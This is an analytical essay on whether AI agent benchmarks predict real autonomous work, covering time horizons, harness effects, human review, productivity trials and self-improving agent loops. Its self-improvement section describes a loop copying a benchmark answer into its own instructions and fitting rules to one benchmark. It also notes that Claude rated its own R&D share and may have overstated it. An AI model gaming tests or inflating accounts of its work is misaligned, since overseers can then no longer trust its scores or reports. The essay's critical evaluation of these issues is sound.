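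A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examines where the agents' performance is uneven. Its main figure, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They do so without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

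These rates show that agents' success in a real workplace depends on the mix of tasks. If the rates held for two teams using the same agents at the same company, a team with 80% training-run checks and 20% inference coding would see the agents succeed 68% of the time. A team with the opposite mix would see 36%. The overall average of 46% would not predict either team's rate well.

The figures have weaknesses that a benchmark doesn't. The human times are estimates, and OpenAI left sessions with uncertain outcomes out of the September data. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain, a 46% success rate among the rest would mean that between 37% and 57% of all tasks succeeded. The September success rates also include tasks in which a person stepped in. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

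Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate on delegated tasks is higher than it would be on all their work. High-level planning, for example, made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. So an agent that succeeded at everything researchers gave it could still be unable to do a researcher's job.

### Do time horizons overstate real work?

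Naam argues that METR's time horizons give a badly misleading picture of real work, based on the November figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google. Naam compares 80% time horizons, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work inside Google. METR had not measured the benchmark horizons directly, so Naam's comparison uses estimates based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

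Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratio of 33 is fairer for OpenAI because both of its figures are for the same models.

Naam thinks benchmarks have a selection bias because tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong are tidier than ordinary work, even in computer science. The results from METR, Epoch AI and the code reviews all support this. But a factor of 33 is much larger than anything those studies measured, and several other differences could explain part of it.

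METR and OpenAI may count human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. In its original 2025 paper, METR found that these people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its own code as the programmers who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error within METR's own timings could also move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

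Critics have also raised the possibility that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for a file that no longer exists. METR tries to remove such tasks from its test. A few of them can have a surprisingly large effect at an 80% success rate, as an example with METR's formula shows. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6, and suppose that a fixed share of tasks of every length is impossible:

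| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 80 of every 85 possible tasks to reach an 80% success rate overall. Its odds of success on a possible task must then be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. It can only do that on much shorter tasks, so the 80% horizon falls by a factor of five, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% are impossible, the agent would have to complete every possible task, and under the formula no task is short enough for that.

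Nobody has published the true share, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that something other than length causes many of the failures. In those figures, the failure rate rises from 20% for 12-minute tasks to 54% for tasks of two to four hours, which are about 14 times longer. In the example with no impossible tasks, the same increase in length would raise it from 20% to about 71%. Unclear requests, missing permissions and impossible tasks would all make the failure rate rise more slowly with length, since they can spoil a short task as easily as a long one.

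Naam also compares June with October and argues that the workplace figures are growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Changes in which tasks people delegate matter most for this comparison. OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Suppose an agent improves from 90% to 95% on well-specified tasks and from 40% to 55% on open-ended ones, and its users respond by raising the share of open-ended tasks from 20% to 50%. Its overall success rate falls from 80% to 75%, although it has become better at both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but tasks of the same length can also become more open-ended. A company could settle the question by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

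Naam's critics also object that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam's argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, so Naam responds to this kind of uncertainty by asking the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Differences in human timing and a modest share of impossible tasks could together explain most of the 33-fold gap, so the gap doesn't show that METR's horizons are 33 times too long. Naam's practical point still holds, because a researcher whose request was unclear, or depended on something the agent couldn't reach, still has no result. For someone planning to leave agents alone with such requests, the relevant success rate is the one for requests as people actually make them.

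### Evidence that better scores mean better work

A test can rank programs usefully even if they succeed less often outside it. The best-known demonstration comes from image recognition, where by 2019 researchers had spent years improving programs against the same test photographs. Many suspected that the programs had become good only at those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. But the programs that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones, and a gain on the old set went with a larger gain on the new one.

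The new photographs were apparently a little harder, which lowered every program's accuracy without favouring any of them much. The shift was mild because the task was still to label photographs of the same kinds of objects. Moving from bug fixes to customer complaints could change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, similarly distinguishes the order of scores from the size of the gaps between them. Lewis expects a model with a higher score to be better at whatever the benchmark measures. But while an increase of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, no known scale of AI capability has equal steps. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. On this view, a company can't predict success at work by subtracting a standard amount from a score.

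OpenAI reports some evidence that its agents have improved at real work as well as on tests. Besides the rising success rates from January to July, it describes a decline in the use of office hours, which several teams held for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Fixing a fault in a company's private systems requires context that no public benchmark contains, so these declines suggest that the agents' troubleshooting skill extends beyond the tests. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its agents are useful, but office-hours attendance was not a measure used to train or select the agents.

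A newer model can also make people faster. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that participants with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with the older Opus 4.6.

### From test problems to open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of agents doing more than their benchmarks required. A benchmark problem normally has a known answer, which the grader compares with the agent's. In October 2026, AI systems solved problems whose answers nobody knew. One result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Computer scientists had widely assumed that every method for solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of values. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted that assumption with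 an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model had found without human input. OpenAI's AI had also refuted it.

A high score on mathematics tests was a sign that a model's ability extended to new research, at least in some cases, but it was a much weaker guide to how often the model would succeed. By September, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for AI models, had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 6 October, OpenAI released manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 research problems, Retraction Watch reported. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

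The fall from 94% to 9% doesn't measure a loss of ability. The two figures may come from different models, and a single prompt may get less out of a model than the best available harness would. The research standard is stricter in one way, because a paper requires a proof while a FrontierMath problem requires only a correct final answer. It is looser in another, because the 372 include problems on which the model made progress without solving them. The most important difference is that each FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author found, while some of the 4,000 research problems may be beyond any known method or have no solution. Human mathematicians had solved none of the open ones, so a person's success rate on the same list would not have been close to 94% either.

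The comparison does show that a score on problems with known answers can't be used to forecast performance on problems without them. The model's 94% score on FrontierMath was about ten times the share of research problems it solved. But it still produced 372 results, which someone who dismissed FrontierMath as exam practice would not have expected.

It also shows that the success rate people need depends on the work. Lewis points out that for work such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and raising it further matters much less. A mathematician loses little when an attempt fails, provided there is an easy way to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A company whose agent answered 9% of customers correctly would have no comparable way to find the correct answers, and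 the other 91% of customers would already have received wrong ones.

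## How much of the result is owed to people and software around the agent?

A mathematician who throws away an agent's wrong proofs and keeps a right one has done part of the work, though the finished proof doesn't show it. Suppose a company announces that an agent wrote its quarterly sales report. An analyst chose that report for the agent because its data were in good order, and wrote in the instructions that returned goods don't count as sales. An engineer built a harness that can search the company's database. The analyst then ran the agent three times, pointed out in one run that it was reading last year's file, picked the best report and corrected two figures in it.

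Each step removed a chance for the agent to fail. Working alone, it would have had to find out about the returned goods and notice the wrong file and the wrong figures. It might have managed some of this, but nobody can tell from the finished report whether it would have.

A company that buys the agent usually gets the harness too, but not the analyst, so the harness counts as part of the product when judging whether the product can work alone, and the analyst's help does not. But in a comparison of two models' capabilities, a difference in harness can mislead as much as a difference in human help.

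### The same model in different harnesses

*MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines an agent as a model together with its harness, so the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical tasks, such as cleaning sales data. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit for each part of the task that was right. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. Four of the models and four of the harnesses show the range:

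| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Goose | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 61.7 | 25.9 | 34.3 |

Qwen beat Gemma by almost 6 points in OpenCode but scored only half as much as Gemma in Goose. Someone who tested them only in Goose would have mistaken Qwen, a capable model, for a weak one. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools, and others to runs where it corrected a faulty request to a tool but then left the work unfinished. Evaluators call the effort to get a model to show what it can do *elicitation*. When elicitation is poor, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

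Most of the loss in scores in this study came from two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot. Averaged over all the models, the other five scored within one point of each other. Choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one for all of them, hardly changed the average score on tasks not used to make the choice, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by almost 3 points. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, so chance probably explains some of the smaller gaps.

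The average scores of stronger models also depended less on the harness, but how often they met every requirement still varied. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the ten models, yet the rate at which it met every requirement differed by 9 points between harnesses. That rate matters more than the average score for judging whether an agent can work alone. Across all the general tasks, about half the attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but 26% earned all of it.

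In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several people. When it ran in Goose, one of the seven harnesses, it kept one participant's revised résumé and earlier declaration. In Hermes, another harness, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant a needless reminder. Luna then checked the files it had saved, but didn't find the mistake because the declaration wasn't among them.

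Other studies have found larger effects. On *ANCHOR* (2026), a coding benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in the Cline harness, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. These ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers include, since one badly matched pair can widen them.

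Other evidence suggests that the model matters more than the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that newer models generally scored higher in the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, whatever the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) points to Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal harness that reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. A leading model apparently needs little help from its harness on such tasks. But a difference of a few points between two models on a leaderboard may come entirely from their harnesses.

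### Similar scores, different amounts of supervision

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The harness changed the share of tasks a model solved by at most 8 points, and with so few tasks most of these differences could be chance. The costs were much further apart. For each task solved, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

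Vats and Golev mention differences in how the harnesses count tokens as one likely cause of that gap. Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to hold the instructions and a growing conversation.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode and OpenHands each solved half the tasks. OpenHands ended 6 of its 50 runs by accepting a plausible but wrong solution, while OpenCode never did. Someone supervising OpenHands would therefore have to check its finished work more carefully than OpenCode's.

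A harness can also handle steps that the model would otherwise have to think of itself. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) distinguishes between steps the model starts itself, steps the harness prompts it to take, and steps the system performs without the model. If the harness always runs the tests before handing in a patch, the patch may be better, but this doesn't show that the model would have thought to run them.

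### Retries and the choice of the best attempt

If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task, five independent attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time. Picking one of the five at random gives a success only 30% of the time, so the other 53 percentage points come from recognising a successful attempt. Credit for those points belongs to whoever does this, whether that is the agent, using tests it wrote itself, or a person. If the benchmark's hidden grader is used to pick the attempt, the result can't carry over to real work, where there is no hidden grader.

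*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a harness that runs the grader whenever the model marks a task finished. If the work fails, the harness reports only that it failed and prompts the model to continue, for up to three hours. This is a sensible way to collect successful runs for training, which was the researchers' aim, but a benchmark score obtained this way would include help that a real user couldn't give. The effect here was small, since only 4.5% of the harness's successful runs included a rejected attempt. Without those runs, its success rate would have been about 15.1% instead of 15.9%.

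The same study shows that extra attempts can easily be mistaken for extra ability. The best of three harnesses solved 565 of 2,929 tasks, and the three together solved 759, or 34% more. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the harnesses' different strengths, and the harnesses did perform best in different subject areas. But the three together also made far more attempts than any one of them. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to give the best harness as many attempts as all three had combined.

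### A reviewer who repairs the failures

Now suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, and a reviewer checks every result, catching and repairing 70% of the failures. Out of 100 tasks, the agent gets 60 right and the reviewer repairs 28 of the other 40, so 88% of the final work is acceptable:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

The 88% is the combined success rate of the agent and the reviewer. A much weaker agent that succeeds 20% of the time would also reach 88% with a reviewer who repairs 85% of its failures, but that reviewer would have to work longer. Suppose a person needs an hour to do each task from scratch, 15 minutes to check the agent's work and another 45 minutes to make a repair. The first reviewer would spend 46 hours on the 100 tasks, and the second would spend 76.

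The reviewer's records can mislead too. If the first reviewer gets tired, or comes to trust the agent, and catches only 30% of the failures, the agent's own work stays the same but the records change:

| Out of 100 tasks | Alert reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 28 | 12 |
| Results approved unchanged | 72 | 88 |
| Wrong results approved | 12 | 28 |
| Acceptable work in the end | 88 | 72 |

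A manager who judged the agent by how often people approve its work unchanged would see a rise from 72% to 88% and might reduce the checking further, even though the share of final work that is acceptable has fallen from 88% to 72%. The final work can get worse even when the agent improves, if the reviewer becomes less careful. If the agent's share of acceptable work rises from 60% to 80% but the reviewer goes from catching 70% of its errors to catching 30%, 86% of the final work is acceptable, down from 88%.

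People become less alert when there is rarely anything to find. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The effect may differ in size for code review, which is more interesting than watching a clock. But as agents improve and their mistakes become rarer, reviewing their code becomes more like Mackworth's test.

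Some evidence from AI companies suggests that human reviewers miss detectable problems. Anthropic estimated in its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that got past human review, according to the news site TokenFeed. The estimate doesn't show how many problems got past, or whether tiredness or trust was the reason. In the example, catching and repairing a third of the alert reviewer's 12 misses would raise the acceptable work from 88% to 92%, but that result would reflect the combined work of an agent, a person and a second AI model.

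### Records of how people use agents

Agent developers can see how much freedom their users give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

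Turn length grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks better models were only part of the cause, and that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This increase could be the start of the overtrust in the example above, but experienced users also interrupted more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong, although they may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction,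 which is help that a success rate doesn't show.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. This fall alone could mean either that the agent improved or that users became less careful. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that the agent improved, but Claude also judged whether a session had succeeded.

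Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest agent turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. Anthropic acknowledges that a time horizon isn't a running time. Failing about half of such tasks is also a good reason for people to keep interrupting the model.

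OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own researchers also measures running time. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This is clear evidence that researchers rely heavily on agents, but many run several at once, and an agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to the total as one that finishes a project. People still set the research priorities and often step in on longer tasks.

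### Who rated the 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's research and development that AI leads. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works entirely without people). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

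Anthropic's own models did the rating and may have overstated their own contribution. Written records may leave out a conversation in which two researchers decided what to try. The 26% figure also depends on where the rater draws the line. More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaboration" or higher, so over 60% was in the category just below "AI-led", and a slightly more lenient rater could have moved much of it up. The 26% could also have been much smaller with a slightly stricter rater.

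The growth since February is harder to dismiss, because a rater with a constant bias would have inflated both figures. But even by Claude's own rating, none of the work reached level 5. Anthropic could test the ratings by asking the people who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answers.

METR, an outside organisation, has since examined evidence from inside Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). This access makes METR's conclusions better evidence than a company's own claim. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Acceleration also reflects what people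 and AI achieve together, so measuring it can't show how much Claude could do unsupervised.

### Do agents make programmers faster?

A randomised trial can measure what AI adds to a person's work by comparing their work with and without it. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). If people misjudge their own speed, their estimates of how much of the work their agent did are unlikely to be reliable.

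The slowdown applied to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable.

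Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some declined to take part in the trial. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has three tasks like that and seven others that take 10 hours each with or without AI. All ten take 76 hours with AI and 130 without it, a saving of 42%. If the programmer submits only the other seven to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

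METR also found it hard to time people who worked on something else while an agent ran, and it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some participants away. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this a little. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the programmers could partly predict where AI would help, the tasks they held back were probably ones where it would have helped most.

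Later evidence points to bigger gains but has weaker controls. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of respondents' work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times, although METR's trial at about that time found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

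Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. An internal survey of 130 Anthropic employees gave an estimate of four times, and TokenFeed reports that the company believes the real figure is somewhat lower.

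Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor added work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Anyone can inspect the code, so this evidence is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it leaves out the time people spent on planning and discarded work.

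The evidence makes it likely that agents now speed up experienced programmers, but nobody has measured well by how much. A speedup doesn't show that agents can work on their own, since a spreadsheet also makes an accountant much faster but can't do the accounts alone.

### What to write down

To credit the agent alone, an evaluator needs a record of the help as well as the outcome. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks and accepts 90 of the results. A fuller record might look like this:

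| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Accepted from a single attempt, with no help | 50 |
| Accepted after a person chose among several attempts | 10 |
| Accepted after a person corrected the agent's course | 15 |
| Accepted after a person repaired the result | 15 |
| Rejected | 10 |

Although 90% of the results were accepted, the agent produced only 50 of them without help, and some of those 50 may contain mistakes that the reviewer missed. The agent might also have recovered without help in some of the 15 runs where a person corrected it. The evaluator can test this by having the agent attempt a random share of the tasks with no human help.

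The record should include what each intervention supplied. An agent that asks which customers to include still deserves most of the credit for the result, since a new employee would ask too, but it deserves much less if someone had to tell it that its figures were wrong. The record should also state the harness version, the number of attempts, and who or what chose among them. It should keep rejected outputs, because a success rate calculated without them will be too high.

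Evaluators can also test the reviewer by slipping in results with known mistakes. If the reviewer catches 28 out of 40, the catch rate is about 70%, give or take 14 points. They should repeat the test after a few months, when the reviewer has grown used to the agent. They should also record the time people spend checking, including time spent on results that turn out to be right. An agent that needs no corrections still saves no time if checking its work takes people as long as doing it themselves.

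## What happens to a score when an agent improves itself against it?

So far, people have written the harness and decided which version to use, but some agents now do part of this work themselves. A self-improving agent changes its own code, prompts, tools or training and keeps some of the changes, usually those that raise its benchmark score. If people then use the same score to measure the improved agent, the score will tend to be too high.

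### The self-improvement loop

Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 benchmark tasks. It reads the records of its failures and finds that it often damages long files, because its editing tool rewrites the whole file. It writes a new tool that replaces only the lines that need to change. A program then runs the changed agent on the 100 tasks. If the agent solves 45, the new version replaces the old one and the next round starts from it. If it solves 38, the old version stays. Researchers call the decision to keep a change a "promotion".

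Many of these systems change only the harness, not the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that the changes may come from the agent itself or from a separate, possibly stronger agent. When a strong model rewrites a weak model's harness, the loop is the same, but the weak agent hasn't improved itself.

The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so current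 systems test each change on a sample of tasks instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The system started with one simple coding agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents so that it can return to an older version if the newest ones don't lead to improvements.

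In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from the archive. An analysis of its public logs by He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule. If a parent has a score of *s* and already has *c* children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / [(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × (1 + *c*)]

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that scores 20%. Weak agents therefore still get a chance to produce something useful.

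The system then usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the failure, including the results of the hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

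*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published results. Polyglot is a set of coding problems in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14% | 38% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
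| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20% | 24.5% |

The agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 16.5 points on the full set, most of which was new to it, so some of the improvement was probably specific to those 50 tasks but most of it wasn't. The agent developed on SWE-bench also did twice as well on Polyglot as the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench.

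The agents made sensible changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it and trying again when a patch was empty. Some also learned to write several patches and choose one. This uses more computation on each task, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts.

The developers also ran the system with parts removed. When each new agent replaced the last one, with no archive, the best score on SWE-bench was 23%. When the original agent wrote all the changes, it was 39%. The developers attributed the gap between 39% and 50% to improved agents being better at making further improvements. That claim needs different evidence from the claim that the final agent solves more tasks.

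### Why the winning score is too high

A self-improvement loop can produce a higher score even if none of its changes help. Suppose it produces eight candidates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so some candidates will score above 50% by luck. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 7 points. On average, the winner will therefore score about 57% on the test tasks but 50% on new ones.

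Nothing was wrong with any of the eight tests. The error comes from choosing a candidate by its score and then quoting the same score. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equal candidates | Excess in the best score, 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 7.1 points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 12.1 points | 6.1 | 3.8 |

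If the candidates really differ, the winner will usually be better than average, but its score will still tend to be too high.

The same error builds up when a loop tests one change at a time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the current best score. On average, it would keep about four of them. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the reported score would rise by about 12.5 points. A chart of the results would show about four steps upward, although the agent had not improved.

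These calculations assume that each candidate's luck is independent. Agents descended from the same parent tend to solve the same tasks, so they are often lucky or unlucky together, and choosing between them inflates the score less. If all eight candidates solved the same tasks, their scores would be equal and choosing one would not inflate the score at all.

The loop also creates a different problem, because it uses earlier results to write its next changes. In an experiment by He, a small model revised its own instructions after being given a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. One revised version contained the line "Answer: 11", copied from that question. More often, a loop might add a rule that suits how one benchmark lays out its files. An evaluator can expose a lucky score by running the same tasks again, but needs new tasks to find a rule like this, because it works on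 the old ones every time.

### Do the gains hold on new tasks?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this with the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three models each revised a simple harness, using 45 tasks for feedback and 10 to choose the best version. The researchers then ran that version on the remaining 34 tasks:

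| Model | Original harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |

The average gain was zero. Each of the 34 tasks is worth almost 3 points, so a small real gain could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown up.

The study also compared revising the harness with using the same number of runs for extra attempts. On all 89 tasks, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the revised harness 67.4%, while an agent that made five attempts and chose the one it judged best averaged 72.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to harness revision, because a company would pay to develop a better harness only once but would pay for five attempts on every future task. That saving matters only if the revised harness is better, and it was no better than the original on the 34 new tasks.

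The results on games were very different. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on a scale that compares its efficiency with a person's. When it could write its own notes, skills and tools as it played, it averaged 77.5 within the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, the two models tested gained less, 13% and 8.5%.

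In these experiments, the agent adapted its harness to each game and was scored on that same game. This is a fair test of whether an agent can learn as it plays, since players are supposed to learn from the game. But nobody tried the harness from one game on another, so the scores don't show that the agent got better at games in general.

*HarnessBank* (2026) reports much better results on new tasks. It used separate training and test tasks in seven areas, including command-line work, mathematics and web research. In six of them, the revised harness raised the test score by 9% to 15.4%, and each gain was more than two standard errors above zero. In the seventh, SWE-bench, the gain was 5.1% on only 26 test tasks, which *HarnessBank* treats as preliminary.

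Two differences may explain why *HarnessBank* succeeded where Wang and colleagues found nothing. First, the agent in *HarnessBank* ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, which often got lost in its own reasoning and returned an empty answer. Much of the gain came from a harness that recovered from this one fault, which occurred in many kinds of task. Second, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the changes to the harness, whereas Wang and colleagues had each model revise its own. *HarnessBank* is therefore good evidence that an automatic loop can find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but weaker evidence that an agent can find them for itself.

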